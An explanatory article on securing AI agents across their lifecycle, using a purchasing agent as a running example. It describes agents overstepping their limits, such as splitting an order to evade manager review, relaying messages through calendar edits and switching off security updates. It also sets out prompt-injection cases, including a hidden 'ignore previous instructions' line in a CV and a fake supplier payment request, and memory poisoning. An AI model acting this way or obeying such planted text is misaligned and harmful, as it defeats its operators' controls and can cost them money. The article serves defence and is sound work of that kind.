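# Securing AI agents with layered defences and human oversight throughout their lifecycle

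## What an AI agent is and how it can cause harm

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots use language models to answer in words. An agent uses the same kind of model, but other software turns the model's output into actions, such as sending an email, changing a file, running a program or starting a bank transfer. Securing an agent means limiting the damage it can do, whether or not someone is attacking it.

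The field has no settled definition of an agent. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. NIST limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. In its reply, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, described agents more loosely as systems that determine what actions to take and then take them on a user's behalf. It also explained that the difference from a chatbot matters for security because an attacker who manipulates an agent gets a bad action out of it rather than a bad answer.

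### The parts of an agent

A company might hand its routine purchasing to an agent. The agent would receive purchase requests from employees, read suppliers' emails, compare their offers, draft contracts and be able to start payments. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a similar system in their joint guidance of May 2026. In their example, a fictional organisation gives an agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and an attacker later uses that access against the organisation.

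The purchasing agent's model interprets requests and works out the next step. Its instructions are text that combines the company's standing rules, such as "use approved suppliers only", with the employee's request.

Tools are the functions the agent uses to interact with the outside world. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. For the purchasing agent, searching the mailbox is retrieval, and sending an email or starting a payment is execution. Memory holds what the agent has stored from earlier work, such as which supplier delivered late last year and which bank account each supplier uses.

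Permissions are the accounts, keys and access rights that decide what the tools can reach. They are easy to confuse with instructions, such as "Never pay more than €5,000", which the model will usually follow. If the payment account itself has a €5,000 limit, that is a permission, and the bank's software enforces it whatever the model produces.

### One purchase request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks for twenty laptops by the end of the month. The scaffolding software combines the company's standing rules, a description of each tool, anything in memory about laptop suppliers, and the employee's request into one long text. The model uses this text to produce a plan, perhaps to find current offers, compare them and draft a contract with the cheapest approved supplier. It then produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs, in this case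 to search the mailbox for laptop offers.

The model cannot search a mailbox itself. The scaffolding recognises the model's call, runs the search with the agent's credentials and adds the result, such as four suppliers' emails, to the end of the text it gives the model. The model then processes the whole text again and produces the next call. This loop of reading, planning and acting continues until the model produces a closing message instead of another call. In simple agents, one model both plans and acts. More complex systems, as Kim and colleagues describe, give these roles to separate models, and some divide the work among several agents.

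Everything the agent reads goes into the same text as its instructions, and that text determines what the agent does next. If the agent reads an email from a supplier, for example, the supplier has written part of the model's input.

In conventional purchasing software, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance, whereas an agent's model chooses the order as it goes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that identical-looking prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding text and systems change. This makes an agent harder to test than a fixed program.

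An agent's exposure to attack depends on its design. Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven dimensions: the trustworthiness of their inputs, the sensitivity of the data they can reach, who defines the workflow, which actions they can take, their memory, their tools and their user interface. More flexibility on any of these makes the agent more useful but also gives an attacker more opportunities. The purchasing agent is at the flexible extreme on four of them. Anyone can email it, its model decides the workflow, it can change things as well as look them up, and its memory lasts from one task to the next.

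An AI agent can cause harm when an attacker manipulates it, when someone compromises the ordinary software or credentials around the model, or when the agent exceeds its task without any attacker involved. NIST similarly separates the weaknesses that agents share with other software from the new risks that come from the model, and it divides those new risks into attacks and the behaviour of uncompromised models.

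### An attacker who manipulates the agent

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's AI system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A dishonest supplier could do the same to the purchasing agent by adding white text to an offer, unseen by the employee who wanted laptops, saying that the buyer has approved the order and that the deposit must be paid today to the account below. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker reaches the agent only through a document. In direct prompt injection, the attacker can put text into the user's own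 input.

The weakness comes from how language models work, and a comparison with databases shows why it is so hard to fix. Many websites take the text a visitor types into a form and put it inside a database command written in SQL. If a programmer has simply pasted the two together, a visitor can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never treats the text as a command.

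A language model has no place to apply such a fix. It takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. People call some parts of the sequence "instructions" and others "data", but the basic mechanism handles both in the same way. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

Developers try to build the boundary in by tagging each passage with its role, such as user request or tool output, and training models to give some roles priority over others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers an explanation of why this fails. It presents evidence that models often process a passage as if it had a different role from the one on its tag, and that the degree of this confusion predicts whether an attack succeeds. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language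 Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes tags, labels and written warnings as useful engineering, but not as a hard security boundary. The survey also lists research on stronger separation, such as blocks of data that a model could read but not obey. These limits apply to current models, and nobody has proved that a better design is impossible.

Most injection attempts fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model withstood every attempt. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, reports that the organiser, Gray Swan, repeated the contest up to August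 2026 and included unintended financial transactions among the harms it tested.

A success rate of 0.5% still poses a risk, because an attacker can easily send many emails. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers also learn from their failures. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* cites earlier work in which human testers and adaptive attacks came close to 100% success on models whose developers had reported near-perfect scores on standard injection tests.

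Attackers can manipulate an agent without giving it instructions. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who supply false values for financial details, as an invoice with the wrong account number would do to the purchasing agent. A filter that searches for suspicious commands would miss this. The agent may also save the false detail and use it later. If it saves the account number in March and pays into that account in May, any checks the company ran on the incoming email will have finished long before, and the payment will look routine. Anthropic calls this persistent memory poisoning and points out that an agent can produce the same failure without an attacker by saving a mistaken inference.

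A successful injection usually causes a loss through the agent's permissions. Security engineers call a trusted program a confused deputy when someone with lower permissions tricks it into using its higher permissions for them. The supplier cannot start a payment from the company's account, but the agent can, so the supplier gets the agent to make the payment. This can happen without hidden text. An employee with no authority over payments could openly ask the purchasing agent to pay a friend's firm, and the payment would go through if the software checks only what the agent may do and not who is asking. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because a programmer can repair a conventional confused deputy but, in his view, cannot fully repair a language model.

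### A break-in to ordinary software or credentials

An agent is also conventional software, so attackers can exploit the same kinds of flaws they exploit in other programs. NIST mentions flaws in authentication and in memory management (the computer's memory, not the agent's stored notes). Agents identify themselves to other systems with secret keys or tokens. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that attackers can steal these when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them badly.

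In the purchasing example, a thief copies the token that the agent uses for the payment system and starts payments directly. The model plays no part in this, so training it to resist injection would make no difference. The payment system records each transfer under the agent's name, so the company may at first investigate the agent instead of the theft.

An attack can be both a break-in and a manipulation. Many tools run on other companies' servers, and whoever controls such a tool can change its behaviour after the purchasing company has approved it. A currency converter, for example, could start returning hidden instructions along with its exchange rates. Anthropic notes that a compromised tool of this kind is both a software risk and a source of prompt injection.

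### Overreach with no attacker

Overreach is an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised, whether or not an attacker caused it. Cases without an attacker are the least familiar to security teams because they involve no malfunction or intrusion. In one example from Anthropic, an agent with no access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In another, an agent that is not allowed to open the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information. Each agent stays within its permissions but pursues the user's goal in a way the user never meant to allow.

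Suppose the purchasing agent's laptop order comes to €9,000, and company rules require a manager to check any order above €5,000. The manager is on holiday and the deadline is close, so the agent places two orders of €4,500. It has permission to place each one, and the laptops arrive on time, but no manager has checked the purchase. Researchers use the term "specification gaming" for cases like this, where a system meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats its purpose. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give an example from computer maintenance, in which an agent told to keep a system running switches off security updates because they require restarts.

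An agent can also overreach because it misunderstands an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The agent may delete every email in either group when the user meant only those in both.

Conventional definitions of a security incident fit such cases badly because they require someone to act without authority, and here the company granted the access. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) began to address this gap by defining an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies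 now use for artificial intelligence under an executive order. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. The two orders for laptops would therefore be uninstructed, though perhaps too minor to count as an incident. A payment that followed from an injected email would not be uninstructed, because an adversary directed it.

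Four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions during training or evaluation between July and October 2026, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at a security company.

### Basic terms of defence

Most of the vocabulary for protecting agents comes from older computer security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's request that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

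Defence in depth means using several different controls so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. A layer is a control, or group of controls, that can stop or limit harm when another has failed. For the purchasing agent, one layer could be a filter on incoming email and another could be a spending limit at the bank.

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task needs, and only while it needs it. The purchasing agent could read offers while comparing laptops, but could not access the payment system until there was something to pay for.

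People can oversee an agent in two main ways while it works. Under human approval, or "human in the loop", a person must permit an action before it happens. For example, the agent prepares the deposit, but the money isn't sent until someone in the finance department agrees. Under human supervision, or "human on the loop", the agent acts without waiting for permission while a person watches and can interrupt. A company can use both, with approval for payments and supervision for emails.

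In their joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners divide an agent's lifecycle into four stages: design, development, deployment and operation. During design, the company decides whether its purchasing agent should be able to start payments at all. Engineers build and test the agent during development, then connect it to the real mailbox and bank account during deployment. Operation covers everything afterwards, including switching to a new model or adding a tool two years later, and cancelling the agent's keys when the company retires it.

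## Why security has to cover the agent's whole lifecycle

A mistake at one of these stages often does no harm until a later one. Suppose the company decides during design that its purchasing agent may start payments of any size. Nothing goes wrong during building, testing or the first months of work, but then a supplier's hidden instructions get past the model and the company loses money. The security team can improve the email filter, but some injections will still get through. A limit on the payment account, set before the agent went into use, would have capped the loss.

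The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a similar delay in an agent that sorts customer support requests. The organisation connects another company's scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and the agent checks its own permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on that first check and makes account changes that it should have checked individually. Weak separation between agents then lets the attacker reach billing and refunds. These weaknesses all existed before the agent handled its first request.

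Harm can also come before release, as the developers' disclosures of unauthorised actions during training and evaluation show.

### Changes after release

A test before release only covers the agent as it was then. Afterwards the company might connect a currency converter, switch to a newer model and give the agent access to a second bank account to get through a busy quarter. None of these changes looks like a new system, so it is easy to skip testing them. Security engineers call it scope creep when permissions grow beyond what the job requires. The agencies advise developers to test agents with different tools, models and levels of access, continue testing throughout development, and keep earlier versions to restore if an agent starts to behave unpredictably.

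An agent's memory changes without anyone at the company deciding to change it, and a false entry saved in one session may do harm in another. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that neither session contains evidence of both the false entry being saved and the harm it causes. In research that Chu cites, attackers who could only send the agent queries succeeded in planting false entries 98.2% of the time. That figure measures only the planting, not any later harm, but a test that starts with an empty memory would miss both.

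### Who can fix which flaw

The developer who builds an agent, the vendor who supplies it and the operator who runs it can fix different flaws at different times. If the agent's software has no way to issue short-lived credentials for a single payment, the purchasing company probably can't add one. But the developer doesn't know which suppliers the company has approved or how large its orders usually are.

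The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners address their design advice mainly to developers, their development advice to developers and vendors, and their advice on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. They also suggest that operators consult the advice on earlier stages when choosing an agent, which is sensible because a buyer has little influence over the design after signing the contract.

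### An attack on a procurement agent

This advice comes from *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced on 1 May 2026. Agencies from the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance produced the guidance. It has 30 pages and more than 100 recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown. The guidance has no legal force, though Mayer Brown expects that it may influence regulators and industry standards.

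The advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access is still current. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), the Canadian edition, repeats it. That edition dates from July and was last updated in September. Taken literally, the advice would rule out a purchasing agent that can start payments.

The agencies sort the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, the connections between agents and tools, and unclear accountability. They illustrate the first group with a story about a procurement agent. They list their controls separately, without matching them to the events in the story, but most of the matches are easy to make.

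In the example, an organisation gives its agent broad access to avoid friction and reviews the permissions only at deployment. Least privilege, with credentials that expired when each job was done, would have prevented this. The agencies also recommend a central service that checks each request as it arrives, so that an old approval does not stay valid forever.

Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output, though nobody has decided that they should. Authentication between agents, which the guidance recommends, would not have helped much here, because the messages really do come from the procurement agent. As Chu points out, a valid signature gives no protection if the signing agent has been compromised. Independent checks on output and strict rules for handing work between agents are more useful. For example, a payment agent could compare each account number with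 the supplier register instead of accepting the number it receives.

An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of the agent's privileges. Regular checks against a list of approved tools and versions might have caught the change. They might also have missed it, because a trusted vendor can unknowingly sign and distribute a tampered-with tool. The agencies also recommend separating the part of the system that reads from the part that acts. This would have been a stronger defence, because a tool connected only to the reading part could not have reached the payment system.

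The attacker sends carefully written requests and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. This is another case of the confused deputy, and no alert goes off because the agent has permission to do all of this. The agencies say a person should approve every high-impact action before it goes ahead, and that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Checking who is making each request would also have blocked requests from someone with no authority over payments.

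Finally, the audit logs delay detection because they show a trusted agent doing its work. It was too late to stop payments that had already gone out, but a separate monitoring system that compared the agent's reports with other systems' logs could have exposed the fraud sooner. Alarms trained on normal behaviour would have been less useful because, as the agencies concede, they tend to miss an attacker who acts under a trusted identity until something clearly abnormal happens.

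An operator who considered these controls only after the attack could tighten permissions quickly, but would have to rebuild the agent to separate its reading and acting parts. The agencies invented the case to illustrate their advice, so it isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen or how often the controls would work.

### Where the lifecycle ends

Singapore's guidance divides the lifecycle differently. Its general guidelines of 2024 run from planning and design to end of life, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore launches comprehensive guidelines to secure AI systems*. In June 2026, after a public consultation, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published *Securing Agentic AI*, an addendum that applies the guidelines to agents. It offers controls across the development lifecycle, a method of assessing risk, and examples such as coding assistants and fraud detection. The addendum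 addresses "system owners", whereas the Five Eyes agencies distinguish between developers, vendors and operators. Using one category is simpler for a company with one agent, but the company has to work out which controls only its supplier can provide.

The Five Eyes agencies' four stages don't include a separate one for withdrawing an agent. When the company retires its purchasing agent, the agent's keys may still work, its memory still holds suppliers' bank details, and other agents may still trust messages sent in its name. The agencies recommend keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing any key that is not in it, all of which would help. But they give no advice on a retired agent's memory, so a company that follows their four stages has to add its own step for that.

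### "Lifecycle" as a single run

Some research papers use "lifecycle" for a much shorter process. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) maps risks to a loop in which an agent perceives, plans, acts, reflects and learns. *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into initialisation, input, memory, decision and execution. During initialisation, the agent loads its settings, plugins and skills (add-on packages of instructions and code). The purchasing agent could pass through all five AGENTWARD phases in a few minutes, all within what the Five Eyes agencies call operation.

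Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about delayed harm on this smaller scale. Malicious text may enter as input, be stored in memory and lead to a harmful action in a later conversation. They therefore give each phase its own layer of protection. Each layer checks the material even if an earlier one let it through, and flags anything suspicious for later layers. For example, if the input layer detects something unusual in a supplier's document but can't confirm an attack, it marks the document so that later layers can apply stricter rules when the agent tries to save or act on its contents.

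Zhang and colleagues built a prototype as a plugin for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can use tools on its user's computer. The prototype

- checks skills and settings for malicious content and unsafe configuration;
- searches tool results for signs of injection;
- inspects changes to memory files;
- uses a language model to review the agent's responses;
- blocks commands that match known dangerous patterns.

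This is less than the full design, which also includes undoing harmful changes and monitoring network traffic.

In one example attack, a skill with a harmless description contains hidden instructions to steal credentials. The first layer detects the mismatch, but the evidence may be too weak to block the skill, so it issues a warning. A later layer detects that the agent is planning to read a sensitive file during an ordinary programming task, and the last layer blocks the attempt. In another example, a web page contains instructions designed to be saved in the agent's memory. The memory layer blocks the change. If it failed, the execution layer could still block the harmful command in a later session.

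Zhang and colleagues say they meant to demonstrate the design, not benchmark it. They report no success rates, don't count the attacks the prototype missed or the legitimate actions it blocked, and don't compare five layers with one. AgentWard is therefore evidence that engineers can place checks at all five phases and pass warnings between them. The two cases can't show whether the layers would fail together under the same attack.

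Protection during a run also doesn't cover some decisions. A plugin can block a suspicious payment, but it can't settle whether the company should let an agent pay suppliers at all. It wouldn't detect that the manager who approved the agent's access left a year ago, either.

### A map of missing defences

Chu looked for gaps by sorting research on two scales. The first divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the governance around it. The second measures the time between planting an attack and its harmful effect, which may come immediately, later in the same session or in another session. The fourth and slowest category covers gradual drift in the agent's behaviour and flaws that lie dormant in a model until something triggers them. The scales form a grid of 28 cells, seven of which contain no published defence.

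| Layer | Immediate | Same session | Later session | Drift or dormant flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Some | None | None | None |
| Planning and reasoning | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Memory | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Tools | Some | Some | Some | None |
| Coordination between agents | Some | Some | Some | None |
| Outside packages and services | Some | Some | None | None |
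| Governance and logging | Some | Some | Some | Some |

To make the map, Chu searched four databases for work published between January 2021 and April 2026. The search returned 1,634 records, and Chu kept 116 papers after removing duplicates and work that did not fit. Chu then grouped the defences into 15 classes and marked every cell that each class is claimed to cover.

"Some" in the table therefore means only that researchers claim to cover a cell. For example, tools for interpreting what happens inside a model count towards all four columns, although Chu considers their practical reach closer to the first. The map also leaves out most defences that companies use but have not described in research papers, because the search excluded vendor advisories, red-team reports and talks at security conferences.

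The empty cells are uncertain too. Chu sorted the papers without a second person to check the choices and claims accuracy only to within one paper per cell, so a cell shown as empty could actually contain a paper. The survey also gives the number of defence papers as 18 in one place and 15 in another. With so few papers spread over 28 cells, some gaps were likely.

According to Chu, researchers have documented attacks in three of the seven cells without a defence: dormant or drifting threats to tools, the same kind of threat to coordination between agents, and attacks through outside packages that take effect in a later session. That count looks too low, because Chu elsewhere assigns six papers, including work on hidden backdoors, to dormant flaws in the underlying model, which is also one of the seven cells.

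A company can still act where a cell is empty. A payment limit, for example, would cap the loss from a dormant flaw just as it would from an injected email. But Chu also found that none of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that cross sessions, drift or lie dormant. This finding does not depend on how Chu drew the grid, and it matters more to someone securing an agent than the empty cells do. A company whose agent does well on those benchmarks still knows almost nothing about whether an entry planted in memory in March could affect a payment in May.

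### The checklist objection

A company with one purchasing agent may reasonably object to a list of more than 100 recommendations. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners do not rank the measures overall or estimate how much each one reduces risk. The company could spend months building the several independent monitoring systems on the list and still not set a limit on its payment account.

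The agencies largely concede that evidence is lacking. They write that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and capture only part of real working conditions, and that such gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

The guidance does give some sense of priority. An appendix sets out the ordinary security measures an organisation should have in place before introducing an agent, and the conclusion puts reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. CISA's announcement summarises the guidance in a few points, starting with using existing security frameworks and limiting agents' access. The procurement case supports the emphasis on access, because narrow permissions would have reduced the resulting damage whichever tool the attacker had compromised.

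The agencies' better answer to the complaint about length is that agents are IT systems, exposed to many of the same threats as other software, and that organisations should protect them within their existing security practice. A company that manages staff accounts, vets its software suppliers and rehearses its response to break-ins has already done part of the work. Its purchasing agent becomes another account to review and another system to include in the rehearsal.

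However, existing practice can't supply all the missing evidence. The agencies warn that rules written for people do not always suit agents and that security tools for agents still have gaps. Some controls carry over easily. For example, a bank enforces a payment limit the same way whether a person or an agent starts the transfer. An injection filter has no comparable record, so the company has to test it on its own agent.

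## How much protection several layers give together

A company that has tested its injection filter knows roughly what share of attacks the filter misses. Its purchasing agent may also have an automatic check on each payment and a person who approves large ones. The number of attacks that get past all three layers depends heavily on whether the layers miss the same attacks.

### Independent and shared misses

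If each of the three layers misses 10% of attacks, independently of the others, then out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first layer, ten get past the second, and one gets past the third. Together, the layers let through 0.1% of attacks, a hundredth of what any one layer would let through alone.

If half of each layer's misses come from a weakness that all three share, about 5% of attacks get through, fifty times as many as before. Of the 1,000 attacks, 50 exploit that weakness and pass every layer. Each layer also misses 50 of the other 950, or about 5.3%, but these misses are independent, so on average fewer than one of those attacks passes all three (950 × 0.053³). A company that tested each layer separately would measure a 10% miss rate with or without the shared weakness.

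Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one weakness defeats several layers at once. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because the same 50 attacks would pass it too.

A weaker layer can therefore be a better addition than a stronger one if it catches more of the attacks that the first layer misses. If the first layer misses 10% of attacks and a second misses 5%, all of which the first also misses, then 5% of attacks get through both. Only 2% would get through if the second layer missed 20% of attacks but did so independently of the first.

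The multiplication is also valid only if every attack meets every layer, and a particular attack may meet only one of three. Chu argues that a control at one level of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a thief who has copied the purchasing agent's payment token never sends an email, so the email filter misses that attack every time.

A company can check whether two layers miss the same attacks by running one set of test attacks against each layer separately. If each layer misses 100 out of 1,000 and the misses are independent, about ten attacks should get past both. If 50 do, the layers share a weakness. This count covers only the attacks in the test, though, and real attackers adapt to the defences they meet.

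### Repeated attempts and interrupted work

Layers also increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. At a success rate of 0.1%, 1,000 independent attempts give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With a single layer that misses 10%, ten attempts give roughly the same chance. The two extra layers therefore force the attacker to make about a hundred times as many attempts, which gives the company many more failed attempts to notice. The company gains little from these failed attempts if the filter discards suspicious emails without telling anyone.

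If the layers share a weakness, an attacker's attempts aren't independent either. Once they have found a message that passes every layer, they can keep sending it until someone fixes the weakness.

Interruptions to legitimate work grow in a similar way. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions, a task with 50 actions has to pass 150 checks. It passes them all with probability 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%, so about 78% of such tasks are interrupted at least once. A single layer would interrupt about 40%. For only one task in ten to be interrupted, each layer could wrongly block only about one legitimate action in 1,400.

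These figures assume that the layers make mistakes independently. If all three wrongly blocked the same actions, they would interrupt no more tasks than one layer does. A company with few interruptions may therefore have accurate layers or layers that duplicate each other.

Better detectors would remove only some of the wrongful blocks. Kim and colleagues attribute many of them to the unclear boundary between safe and unsafe instructions. They also warn that one defence can weaken another. For example, software that cleans up incoming text may delete safety instructions that a later filter relies on.

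### Weaknesses that an agent's layers may share

The most obvious weakness that layers can share is a model that checks its own actions. OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, has its model rate the risk of every tool call and requires the user's consent for those rated high, so the human approval layer depends on the model's judgement. If an injection leads the model to treat a dangerous command as routine, the model may also rate the command as low risk, and the user never sees a request.

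A different model could do the checking, but it may make similar mistakes if it was trained in a similar way. A rule in ordinary software avoids this problem. For example, the purchasing company could require a person to approve every payment to a new account, whatever score a model gives the payment. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends such fixed rules, in line with the Five Eyes agencies' advice that an agent should never decide which of its actions need approval.

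Two layers can also fail together because they read the same untrusted text. If the agent and a separate checking model both read a supplier's email, instructions hidden in it can influence both. The person overseeing the agent may be exposed to such text too. AutoGPT, another open-source agent, used to pass web content straight to its operator's screen. According to Kim and colleagues, an attacker could use a malicious page to hide what the agent was doing or trick the operator into approving it. Later versions filter the content, though incompletely. A safer payment check would receive only the proposed payment, the employee's original request and the supplier register, not the email.

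One stolen credential can defeat several layers of defence, even if they share nothing else. Suppose the purchasing agent, the payment check and the audit log all use the same administrator key. Anyone who steals it can switch off the check, make a payment and delete the record. If the keys were separate, the thief would need several of them to do all this. Microsoft also advises companies to give each agent its own identity, distinct from its user's, so that they can restrict or cancel one agent's access and later tell whether the agent or the person acted.

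The last of these weaknesses is a single administrator. If one person writes the filter's rules, sets the payment limit and chooses who approves payments, that person's mistake or stolen password can defeat all three layers. The company could let the finance department set the limit, or require a second person to confirm any increase.

A limit enforced by the bank avoids most of these problems. It doesn't depend on a model or on the content of emails, and the agent can't change it with its key. But it doesn't detect fraud, so any payment below the limit still goes through. The company needs the limit alongside the filter and the approval step because it fails for different reasons than they do.

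### The layers in six real agents

Kim and colleagues examined which defences six open-source agents have. OpenHands, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are programming agents, while Browser Use, Nanobrowser and Skyvern carry out tasks on websites.

| Agent | Input filter | Output check | Access control | Human approval | Separated privileges | Credential protection | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
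| Codex | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| OpenHands | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Browser Use | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nanobrowser | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skyvern | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" includes partial defences, which cover only some threats or need considerable manual work. Even a defence the survey rates as full may be inaccurate, because Kim and colleagues judged coverage and automation, not success against attacks.

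None of the agents had identity management or formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system obeys stated rules. They also lacked information flow control, which tracks where data came from so that untrusted text cannot influence sensitive actions.

The programming agents have no input filters. Kim and colleagues explain that these agents usually work in folders their users trust, so developers concentrate on restricting actions. But a trusted folder can still contain a document with hidden instructions. The web agents don't need human approval for their actions, even though they read pages from anywhere and may handle purchases or personal data. All six agents record their activity, but none automatically searches the records for suspicious patterns.

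Codex combines a sandbox with user approval. By default, it runs commands in the sandbox, an isolated environment where they can access the working folder but not the network. The model must ask the user before running a command outside it. Most commands therefore run within fixed limits, and the user only has to judge the exceptions. Gemini CLI relies mainly on user approval, and the operating system does not restrict access further unless the user sets up an isolated environment. This gives users less protection if they approve a harmful command, and people tend to approve requests less carefully when they are frequent.

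Kim and colleagues also studied five vulnerabilities reported in AutoGPT since 2023. The developers' repairs limited the damage an attack could do, for example by making a configuration file read-only, but did not address the injections that could exploit the flaws. Kim and colleagues consider this a gap. Limiting the damage is still a reasonable place to start, since nobody can reliably prevent injection, though each repair protects only part of the system.

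The survey dates from March 2026 and examined particular versions, such as Codex 0.53.0. The agents have changed since then, so the table may not describe their current versions. The survey also covered only six open-source products, which can't represent the agents that companies build for themselves.

### Accidents that pass several barriers

Industrial safety researchers studied combined failures long before AI agents existed. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) examined disasters including Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. He found that most of the systems had elaborate safety devices, and that the disasters happened only when several faults coincided. Many of those faults had been present for a long time.

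Reason distinguishes active failures, which have an immediate effect, from latent failures, which may do no harm until something else triggers them. An employee's approval of a fraudulent payment is an active failure, while the design decision to let the purchasing agent start payments of any size is a latent one.

As evidence, Reason cites an analysis of 180 event reports from nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984. Investigators identified 387 root causes, at least 92% of them human, but only about 8% began with the plants' operators. Most came from maintenance or decisions by managers. The percentages can't be applied to AI agents, and they depend on how investigators define a root cause. But they suggest that a company investigating a fraudulent payment should look beyond the person who clicked "approve".

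Reason later compared defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every barrier has holes, and harm occurs when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a paper about how the comparison is used in medicine, describes the holes as opening and closing at random. That description fits accidents better than attacks, because an attacker searches for holes and can keep trying until several line up.

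The holes may not be independent even when nobody is attacking. Reason argues that a poor decision by senior managers can create weaknesses throughout an organisation. If the purchasing company insists on launching its agent before the end of the quarter, engineers may cut testing short, finance may postpone the payment limit, and the employees who approve payments may not be trained. The same deadline would then have weakened three layers that have no technical part in common.

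Reason acknowledged that this account was still far from a workable theory. It would be of little practical use if investigators could recognise latent failures only after an accident.

### Defences that decay without anyone noticing

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, thought that adding defences could make their failures harder to notice. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, he explained that people can drive through Paris in the rush hour because they see the effects of their mistakes at once and correct them. In a system with several defences, someone can disable one and see no effect because the others still work. Unless managers take special precautions, such faults accumulate until enough of them coincide to cause an accident. Rasmussen called this "the fallacy of the defence-in-depth practice".

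How long faults stay hidden makes a large difference to the protection that several layers give together. Suppose each of three defences breaks once a year and stays broken for 36 days, so that each is out of action about 10% of the time. If the faults are independent, all three are out together for nearly nine hours a year. If a regular test finds each fault within four days, that falls to about half a minute. Making the faults ten times rarer would have about the same effect, but a regular test is often easier to arrange. Rasmussen likewise expected more benefit from finding hidden errors sooner than from trying to prevent them.

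Pressure to save money makes the decline more likely. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argues that people naturally look for easier and cheaper ways to work, and that an unused defence gives them no sign that they have gone too far. The Zeebrugge ferry disaster followed decisions about the ship, harbour, passengers and timetable, made by people who were trying to do their own jobs efficiently and could not easily see how their decisions combined.

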